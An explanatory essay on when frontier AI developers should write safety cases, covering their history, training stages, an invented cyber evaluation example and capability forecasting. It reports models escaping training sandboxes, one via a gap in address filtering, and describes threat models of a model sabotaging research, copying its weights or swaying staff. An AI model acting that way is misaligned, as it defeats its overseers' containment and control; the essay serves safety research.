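# When to write the safety case for a frontier AI model: before training or after evaluation

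## What a safety case is, and the points at which one can be written

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument, and a regulator or board uses the result to decide whether the system may go into service. Nuclear operators, oil companies, railways and the armed forces in the United Kingdom have used safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, AI companies and governments have been adapting the method to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones.

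Adapting safety cases to frontier AI raises the question of when to write them. Engineers can inspect a reactor's design before it is built. The developer of a frontier model chooses the data, computing power and training method but learns what the model can do only after training, so a safety case written earlier has to make claims about a system whose capabilities are still unknown. If the developer waits until after the tests, it already knows the results and can easily pick a standard that the model happens to meet.

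### The parts, and an example from an aircraft engine

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Engineers more often use the terms claim, argument, evidence and context, which mean much the same. The claim is what the writer wants to establish. The evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records, and the argument explains why they support it. The context is the conditions under which all of this holds, including which version of the system is used, by whom and for what purpose. The writer bears the burden of proof, since the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

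Context matters in a safety case because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong use. Kelly (2003) illustrates this in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* by inviting the reader to try arguing that an ordinary house brick is safe. He adds, from his experience of reviewing safety cases, that the argument is the part writers most often neglect. They supply hundreds of pages of failure tables and leave the reader to guess what they show, and a document like that is not a safety case even if it is titled as one.

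An aircraft engine controller shows how the parts of a safety case fit together. *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, by Kelly, Bate and colleagues, describes a new design that spreads the work of one central computer over groups of duplicate processors, which vote on each output. One claim in the safety case is that the risk of an intolerable failure is sufficiently low. The context defines an intolerable failure as a control output that is missing, unwanted, wrong or mistimed, and "sufficiently low" as no more than one such failure in a million flight hours. That limit comes from allowing the whole engine to cause the loss of an aircraft about once in 100,000 flight hours and allotting a tenth of that rate to the controller.

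The team then splits failures into two kinds that call for different evidence. For parts that wear out at random, the team offers a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a catastrophic failure to the component faults that could produce it, along with reliability targets for each component. Identical processors would all share any design error, so the vote would not catch it. For these errors, the evidence is that the team followed the development process that civil aviation reserves for systems whose failure would be catastrophic. In a separate branch on timing, the team cites requirements with more than ten million hours of safe operation on similar engines, followed by simulation and then engine trials. The argument was preliminary, so it referred to evidence that the team still had to collect.

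### From nuclear licensing to other industries

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces them to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, which led to a licensing act in 1959 and a revised one in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes 1965 as the formal start. The method spread offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that every operator should submit a safety case for each of its installations (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992. Some accounts, including *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), date the origin of safety cases to Piper Alpha, which is more than twenty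 years too late.

Britain's railways adopted safety cases next, in 1994, after a run of fatal accidents and during privatisation. The Ministry of Defence began using them in the mid-1990s. In civil aviation, air traffic services write safety cases, but aircraft certification does not require them, and aircraft still have an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation built on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted the method because stating their reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. That is a sensible reason, but it is weaker support for the method than AI developers might assume when they borrow it from safety-critical industries.

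### The phased safety case

Engineers used to write the safety case after they had finished design and analysis. Kelly describes how this failed at the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. The designers completed a firm proposal and handed it to the safety department, which found hazards so serious that no convincing case was possible. An expensive redesign could not be defended either. Only the third design, which took the safety case into account from the start, could be. This is a single example, and Kelly remarks that few firms care to publicise such failures. He adds that people who must defend a finished design tend to rely on probability calculations, when starting the safety case earlier might have led to a design feature that removed the hazard.

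A phased safety case is issued in successive versions as a system is designed, built and used. Def Stan 00-55, a British defence standard for software, names at least three versions.

The preliminary version follows the review of the system's requirements and usually precedes any detailed design. It sets the scope, lists the main hazards and the safety requirements (target failure rates, for instance), and describes how the developer intends to argue for safety and with what kinds of evidence. Kelly and colleagues write that the hazards and their risk ratings "may well change" in later versions, while the roles and procedures for managing safety should stay fairly stable. Submitting the preliminary version lets the developer seek the regulator's agreement, perhaps only informal, to the approach.

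The interim version comes after the initial design and some early checks, and revises the argument to fit what the designers now know. The operational version comes just before the system enters service and contains the complete evidence that the system, as built and tested, meets its requirements.

Nuclear regulators divide the process into more stages. *Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the early case as mostly a statement of intent, claims and principles. Before construction, the operator should show that the detailed design meets the safety objectives. Before operation, it should show that the plant as built also meets them and that the earlier assumptions remain valid. At the Sizewell B power station, the operator had to present a separate case before loading fuel, before generating power, and before exporting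 power to the grid. The guide also states a general rule that a safety case should address how hazards will be controlled "before any associated risks materially exist". Applying that rule to a frontier model requires knowing when its risks begin.

### How a frontier model comes into being

Developers start by planning a model's size, data and computing budget. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that scores well. Models that act as agents attempt these tasks in training environments, which are computers with tools and files.

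Testers then try to find out what the model can do. Their results depend on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Next, the company's own staff may use the model (internal deployment), and finally the public gets access. In practice the stages overlap, because staff may test or use an early version while training continues.

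A law, a regulator or the company's own policy could demand a safety argument at any of these points.

| Point | What the developer knows | What is still cheap to change |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | The plan, results from earlier and smaller models, and forecasts | Data, architecture, size, security, and whether to train at all |
| Before reinforcement learning | How well the model predicts text, and first measurements of its abilities | Training tasks and rewards, the isolation of the environments, monitoring |
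| During reinforcement learning | The model's behaviour so far, with its abilities still changing | The remaining tasks, the monitoring, and whether to pause |
| After testing | Scores on tests of dangerous ability, as good as the elicitation behind them | Filters, usage rules, small amounts of corrective training |
| Internal deployment | Test results, then the model's behaviour in real work | Staff access, the model's permissions, monitoring |
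| Release | All of the above, plus the record of internal use | Terms of access; almost nothing once the developer has published the weights |

At each later stage in the table, developers know more about the model but have fewer easy choices left. Feakins and colleagues, who are critical of how AI researchers have used safety cases so far, point to decisions made near the top of the table. A developer can alter training to limit what a model learns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It can also consider whether to build an architecture that performs better but whose written reasoning is harder for humans to follow. A safety case started at the testing stage can record such decisions but can do little to influence them. One finished before reinforcement learning relies on a guess about what that training will add.

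A safety case can cover a model's training as well as its release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case for AI as an argument about safety in "a particular training or deployment context". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and treats a full safety case as the aspiration.

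### Why harm can precede release

Most products endanger the people who buy them, so testing before sale is enough. Car makers crash-test a model before anyone buys it, and a car still in the factory hurts nobody. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, argues in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that AI differs in three ways.

One risk is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model. METR notes that closing public access ends misuse by the public, and ending internal use ends the harm from that use, but stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the existing weights are still worth stealing. Under the nuclear regulator's rule, the part of the safety case about theft is therefore due before the weights are worth stealing.

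The company's own staff could also misuse a powerful model for private or ideological ends, without anyone outside knowing that it exists. Finally, a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines or try to win over staff, possibly during training. METR still regards testing before release as necessary, but argues that it comes too late for these risks.

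This argument had no incidents to support it in January 2025, but several had occurred by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed in July that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had produced failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and that the company had paused access. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted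 training environment after finding a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. These incidents support METR's concern about a model's own actions, but they are not evidence either way about theft or misuse by staff.

### What a developer can fix early

A safety case has several parts that a developer could settle at different times, so the demand to "write the safety case before training" is ambiguous. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a present-day model, which helps to separate these parts. They use an inability argument, in which a model is considered safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

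The sketch's top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk in its deployment context. A developer can write this claim on the first day, although the context may change if a planned chatbot becomes an agent with access to people's computers. The sketch then defines a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Like the engine controller's one in a million, this threshold is a judgment about what society should tolerate. Learning more about the model gives the developer no reason to change it, so there is little reason to wait before setting it.

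Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or stop, are harder to set in advance. In the sketch, experts choose these levels, and they could do so before the model exists. But a threshold rests on a theory of how an ability leads to harm, and a theory that suits a model answering questions may not suit one that works unattended for days very well.

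The evidence plan states, before results exist, which tests the developer will run, how it will score them and what decision follows from each result. A developer can publish a long list of tests and leave out the last item, the decision rule, but then a bad score doesn't oblige anyone to act. The sketch contains a small decision rule, an expiry condition. It allows a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for a set amount of further training. Once the model has used up this margin, the developer must write a new case.

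The remaining part, the finished argument, needs results, so it cannot be written before there is a model to test. People who insist that a safety case must come before training may mean the claim, the risk level and the plan, while those who call this impossible may mean the finished argument, and both can be right. They disagree about when to set the thresholds, the evidence plan and the decision rule. A developer that leaves these open can adjust them to fit the scores, but one that sets them early may face a capability surprise, in which the model can do something nobody predicted when the plans were made.

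## The dispute over when to begin, with one argument written both ways

Nearly everyone who writes about safety cases for AI agrees that developers should think about safety before they train a model. They disagree about whether the safety case should include that thinking, and whether developers should still be bound by it once they have the test results.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, tie the case to release, and it covers use in a particular setting during a set "deployment window". Their method divides the whole system into subsystems, such as an AI agent and a classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer works out how each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and then how several could cause one together. That is hard to do before anyone knows what the subsystems will be. They concentrate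 on deployment, though they mention that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about continuing a training run.

Buhl and colleagues would start sooner. They advise developers to sketch the intended argument from system design onwards, use the sketch to find safeguards worth building into the model, such as filtering the training data, and keep records that the final case may need. But they don't treat the sketch as binding. They warn that highly specific commitments made in advance may suit future systems badly, because researchers understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. They value safety cases partly because a company can use one to justify a later judgment that its safeguards are sufficient. A developer could follow all of this advice and still decide which evaluation results are good enough after seeing them.

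*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2025) discusses separate components for separate stages, including a "pretraining safety case". In an accompanying post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a smaller use during development. An engineering team deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing from a bank could consult a safety case that the company keeps revising. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system.

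Feakins and colleagues object both to a safety case built around release and to a separate pretraining case. They argue that developers who write the case at the end present a system as safe because they could not find anything wrong with it, and leave out the decisions that were supposed to make it safe. A separate pretraining case, in their view, can miss how pretraining interacts with the other stages of development. They want a single argument that runs from design to retirement.

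Their objection to splitting the case is the weaker of the two. British nuclear operators already divide their cases by stage and recheck the earlier assumptions. Feakins and colleagues' sample argument also divides the controls on each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment. A pretraining case would do the damage they fear only if nobody carried its assumptions into the next case.

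A developer can start a safety case early without committing to its thresholds early. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning safety arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues, the critics who want the earliest start, object that a safety case should stay flexible and fit its context, so they do not ask for fixed thresholds. Under their approach, a developer would have a much better record of its decisions but could still adjust the thresholds to fit the results.

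### The comparison with aircraft engines

Feakins and colleagues base much of their argument on aviation. Aircraft are safe to fly, they write, because engineers made certain decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Manufacturers do test aircraft, including for bird strikes, but these tests are one step in a longer argument.

In aviation, arithmetic supports them. The engine controller described earlier had a limit of one intolerable failure per million flight hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT). For a failure-free test to rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 0.05, which takes about three million hours, or some 340 years on a single engine. Engineers therefore need evidence about the design.

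But engineers design an engine part by part, so the controller's designers could set a reliability target for each component. No one can assign a share of a model's hacking ability to one layer of the network or one batch of data, because the ability comes from training as a whole.

This difficulty arises in an example from Feakins and colleagues, who sketch how a developer might reduce the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The pretraining data covers dangerous topics and is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers, adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before answering, and formally accepts the risk that remains. Recording these decisions in order is useful, but the developer has to test the trained model to say how much risk remains after any of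 them. Evidence about an aircraft's design gives engineers confidence that tests could never supply, whereas evidence about a model's design is convincing on the question of its abilities mainly because of test results.

The comparison works better for what surrounds the model. Engineers do build access controls, network isolation and monitoring part by part, and they can make arguments about them before the model exists. A case for containing a training run could look much like the case for an engine.

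### Naming the hazards in advance

An early case also needs a list of what could go wrong. The engine team needed only four entries, but Feakins and colleagues admit that it is unclear which hazardous events belong on the list for a frontier model. Existing proposals differ. Clymer and colleagues count harm as catastrophic at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while Buhl and colleagues include a model's ability to help make weapons. Feakins and colleagues also ask when a badly specified goal, a familiar fault in AI training, becomes a hazardous event. This might happen when the damage could reach billions of dollars, when someone could foresee deaths, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming. Other industries have established standards that help to settle such questions, but frontier AI does not yet have them.

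The boundary of the system is just as uncertain. A model that answers questions in a chat window needs a different safety case from the same model with a browser, a code terminal and a week to work unattended, and the company may decide after training which one to release. This is a reason to write the case late, but a weaker one than it seems, because developers cannot list every hazard after training either. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, say that it is hard to claim any safety analysis is complete because these systems are opaque and can do such a wide range of things.

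### Whether writing the case distorts judgment

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects to writing a safety case at any stage. He argues that it would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers because their task would be to argue that a model is safe, and that pressure to make the company look good would make this worse. He thinks a company that failed to produce a good case would very likely carry on anyway, and he doesn't expect companies to write serious cases that hold up against the risks that worry him most. He would have them publish risk reports instead. These would compile the evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents and interviews with staff, and outside experts would review them.

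Greenblatt considers the objection that this takes the burden of proof off developers. Evidence will be sparse, the objection goes, and the company will control most of it. A report that finds no compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to go ahead, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but doubts that a failure to demonstrate safety would move anyone to strong action. Events in 2026 fit that expectation so far. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after a model had escaped its sandbox, which was evidence of danger rather than just a failure to demonstrate safety.

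Feakins and colleagues answer that he is describing safety cases done badly, which safety engineers call "paper safety", and that a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Starting early helps with part of the problem, because before training there is no finished model to defend and a researcher can write down which results would count against the claim while less is at stake. But the company has already planned the run and perhaps bought the computing power, and it may still go ahead after a bad result. Neither side offers measurements of how the format affects researchers' judgment.

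In practice the two kinds of document may be closer than the dispute suggests. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes a report on the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Although the talk's title uses the term "safety case", Anthropic has committed to writing such "risk reports" for every future model that advances the frontier. Reviewers disputed some details of the report but agreed that it had shown the risk to be very low. Bowman also says that his team did not end up making the argument it had first expected to make, which he now considers not very workable. A rule that fixed the whole outline at the start would have held the team to that argument.

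### Revising the case when an assumption fails

A dynamic safety case states when the developer will revise it. The writer attaches a measurement to each assumption that could fail. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the case relies on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, so the developer tracks the actual rate after release. Certain events also trigger an update, such as a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) or a large improvement in the tools around the model.

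Goemans and colleagues rely on revision to deal with attacks that nobody has thought of. Their template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which testers can list and try, and novel ones, which they may be unable to foresee. For novel attacks, the developer offers evidence that it monitors threats, has a written procedure for revising the case, and can take the model offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues complain that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim with no argument in between. The missing argument matters because the evidence suggests that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond, whereas the claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of such an attack.

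The template also lists ways this arrangement could fail. Harm might spread faster than the company can respond, and the company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If it has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them, so a safety case for an open model has to anticipate more at the start.

Planning to revise the safety case makes a wrong early guess less harmful. But each revision also gives the developer a chance to relax the standard, so it matters who can approve changes and whether old versions stay on record.

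### One cyber argument, written before and after the result

The conventional branch of the template is an inability argument about cyber risk, meant to hold even with no safeguards. The strongest models of 2026 are well past the capability level it tests for, so this kind of argument now suits only weaker models. But its parts are easy to tell apart, which makes it a good example of what changes with timing.

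Goemans and colleagues start from a risk model made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The concern is that the AI might raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They deliberately choose an easy scenario because a model that cannot help with it is unlikely to help with anything harder. Testers then use capture-the-flag exercises in place of real attacks. The solver has to find a "flag", usually a random string hidden in the target system, and a computer can score the attempt. The template expresses the acceptable risk in words because Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably turn such scores into a probability of harm.

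Suppose that a company writes its case before pretraining. The company and all the numbers that follow are invented.

The company claims that its model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding or exploiting these vulnerabilities. It can make this claim and measure both skill levels before the model exists. It picks 100 discovery tasks and 100 exploitation tasks, then recruits 20 non-experts and 20 apprentices to attempt them with only internet search to help. The non-experts solve 12% of each set and the apprentices 40%.

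The company sets its threshold at 30% on each set, ten points below the apprentices' score, to allow for tools and prompts that outsiders may invent later. It also fixes the elicitation effort. Staff will give the model a browser and coding tools, fine-tune it on practice tasks, and improve the set-up in rounds, running both sets of tasks after each round. They will stop only when two rounds in a row each add less than two points to either score. Under the decision rule, the company may rely on inability if both final scores are below 30%. Otherwise, it must make a new case based on safeguards or hold back the release.

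After training, the model solves 24% of the discovery tasks. On exploitation it scores 21%, 26%, 29%, 32%, 33% and 33% in successive rounds, and then the stopping rule ends the work. The final 33% is over the threshold, so the inability argument fails.

Suppose instead that the company had written nothing down beforehand and starts its safety case already knowing these scores. The table shows what it could change and the effect each change would have on its own.

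| Part | Before training | After the result | Outcome of this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Same words | No change |
| Tests | 100 exploitation tasks | 94 tasks, leaving out six whose solutions are online (the model solved all six) | 27 of 94, or 28.7%: pass |
| Combining the scores | Each set must pass separately | Average of the two sets | 28.5%: pass |
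| Threshold | 30% | 40%, the apprentices' own score | 33%: pass |
| Elicitation | Six rounds, under the stopping rule | Three rounds | 29%: pass |
| Decision rule | At 30% or more, no release on an inability argument | Release with monitoring, and a review after six months | Release at 33% |

The claim is unchanged, and any one of the five changes elsewhere is enough to get the model released. The template supports several of them. One of its sample claims is that the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline", which would justify the 40% threshold. Under the template, elicitation can be lighter when the imagined attacker is unskilled, and tasks should resemble real attacks, which gives the company grounds for dropping some. Someone who reads only the finished document would see a sensible claim, a reasonable test and a passing score.

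Goemans and colleagues see part of this danger, warning that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly on. They suggest having outsiders validate the selection. That helps only if the outsiders know which tasks the company left out, because each of the remaining 94 may be fair. A dated plan lets them compare the final selection with the planned one, which is the purpose of pre-registration in medicine and psychology.

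Some late changes are correct. If the solutions to six tasks were online, the model may have memorised them, and counting those tasks would overstate its ability. But the company looked for faults only among the tasks the model had solved. Suppose a checker who has not seen the scores reviews all 100 tasks and finds the same six leaks, and also finds broken servers in six of the tasks the model failed. Removing all twelve leaves 27 solved out of 88, or 30.7%, which puts the model over the threshold again. The company could have written this check into its plan before training, without knowing which tasks would turn out to be faulty.

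A score of 33 out of 100 is also noisy. If the tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, the standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 100), or about 4.7 points, and the 95% range runs from roughly 24% to 42%. A company that writes its safety case after evaluation can truthfully report that the score does not differ significantly from 30%. An early plan can specify whether such an uncertain result counts as a pass. If it requires the top of the range to be below 30%, the model passes only with a score of 21% or less.

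The early version can also go wrong. Suppose the model scores 15% and 18%, which passes even on that strict reading, but staff then discover that it can run thousands of simple attacks at once for very little money. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a framework built around raising an attacker's skill does not account for larger or more frequent attacks. If the company followed its plan exactly, it would release the model, when it should instead change the claim in response to the new evidence. To allow for this, it could let its own staff tighten any part of the case at any time but require an outside reviewer to approve anything that loosens it. The company could then act on the new danger at once, but it would need the reviewer's approval before making any of the five changes in the table.

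## What can be known about a model before training and after it

The invented company in the cyber example set its 30% threshold without forecasting its model's score. Real developers do make forecasts, and their forecasts of pretraining loss are very good. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

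### Forecasting the loss

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computing power on training. They usually describe this with a scaling law of the form

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is the computing power and L is the loss. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates L∞, A and α from small models.

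Suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power, and measures losses of 2.500, 2.413 and 2.335. The second drop is about 11% smaller than the first, which corresponds to an α of 0.05. If the drops keep shrinking at that rate, the loss will be about 2.27 at 1,000 units and 2.20 at 10,000. The company can calculate these figures before paying for the larger runs.

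According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any of the run's results, and came very close.

But it is hard to say what a loss of 2.20 means in practice. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. In the invented example, ten thousand times the computing power lowers the perplexity from about 12 to about 9, and nobody can work out from that whether the model will find a vulnerability in a power company's software.

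### From loss to skill

OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's skill at solving short programming problems from a set called HumanEval. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The report shows a very accurate prediction for one group and describes four of the others as almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

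The method needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no trend to extend. This seriously limits its use in a safety case, because small models are likely to lack the dangerous abilities altogether. The report also describes a task on which the trend was misleading. The model had to judge whether a bet had been sensible when someone made it, ignoring how it turned out. Performance had been getting worse as models got larger, but GPT-4 did the task well.

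*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects many such surprises. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then improved sharply.

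Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and earns credit only if every step is right. As a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, its score on the whole task rises from about 1% to 12% to 36%, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. They found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

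This makes forecasting look more feasible, but it doesn't remove the problem for a safety case. An attacker usually has to get every step right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A developer could measure the steps separately in small models and multiply the results, but only if it knew the steps in advance. It might know them for a well-understood cyberattack, but it can't know them for an attack that nobody has thought of.

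### Forecasts of what agents can do

More recent forecasts mostly extend trends in ability over time, without using the loss. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared the forecast with four later models, including o3 and GPT-5, and found that they reached their predicted lengths one to three months early. At that doubling rate, the tasks were 10% to 35% longer than expected, a modest error.

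The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons for newer models are growing about tenfold a year, whereas doubling every seven months gives a factor of 3.3. At the tenfold rate, a developer that had planned around seven-month doubling would underestimate time horizons by a factor of about three after a year.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues instead predicted too much progress. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), they tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models, then predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. The best published score at that point was about 81%, although they had worried that their method might be too conservative.

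Trends can also change pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in only three of four measures. The fourth, based on a test that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, followed a straight line, so a company using that test as its early warning would not have seen the acceleration.

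The trend may also bend at different times for different companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and in Anthropic's only in late 2025. If so, a company could have fitted a trend line to its own past models, found it reliable for years, and still been wrong about its next model.

### The loss figures of 2026

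In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining only. He wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

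This doesn't refute scaling laws, because they relate loss to computing power for a given way of training, whereas METR's lines relate loss to time. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If that is right, OpenAI's staff could have predicted much of the drop from their small experiments, while an outsider extending the line through past releases could not. The drop might also be partly a measurement artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

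Even a perfect forecast of the loss would have been little help in predicting ability in these years. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

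In 2026 the opposite mismatch occurred. The loss departed from its trend while two general indices of ability stayed on theirs. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 reasoning models with published weights from each model's release date and its base model's loss. The two together explained 90% of the variation in scores, so overall ability is fairly predictable for models like these. But loss alone misses some of the improvement. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models' scores. Ivanov isn't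 sure that the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

Pachocki matched levels of loss to particular abilities, which Yang (2026) lists in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据*. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Major advances in hacking and higher mathematics came below 0.8, and models began solving long-open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between 0.68 and 0.70, Pachocki expects new abilities that nobody yet has tests for. OpenAI drew up this list after seeing what its models could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

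Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and pass each one only once they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. A loss limit works well as an early commitment because a developer can tell before a run whether it is likely to cross it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's concerns, adds that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. More of the progress would then come from reinforcement learning, where forecasts are worst.

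### What a plan from late 2025 would have missed

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Its scores rose so fast in 2026 that they are a useful caution for anyone planning a year ahead, though the test doesn't measure danger. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, launched it in March, the best model scored 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that lets the model keep its private reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two set-ups.

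| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.50% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

A company that finalized its tests in November 2025 could not have included ARC-AGI-3, which did not yet exist. It might have used the previous version, a set of static puzzles. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so the test seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. A year later, the winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. The company would have learned from the old test that its new model was much better, but very little about how the model would do in an unfamiliar setting where it had to act.

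A threshold would have held up better than the tests. If the company had promised to strengthen its safeguards once a model scored 50% on the static puzzles, the promise would still have taken effect, but much sooner than expected, which would have disrupted the company's timetable. A developer that expects to reach a threshold in three years can put off building the safeguards, and if the model reaches it in one, they won't be ready.

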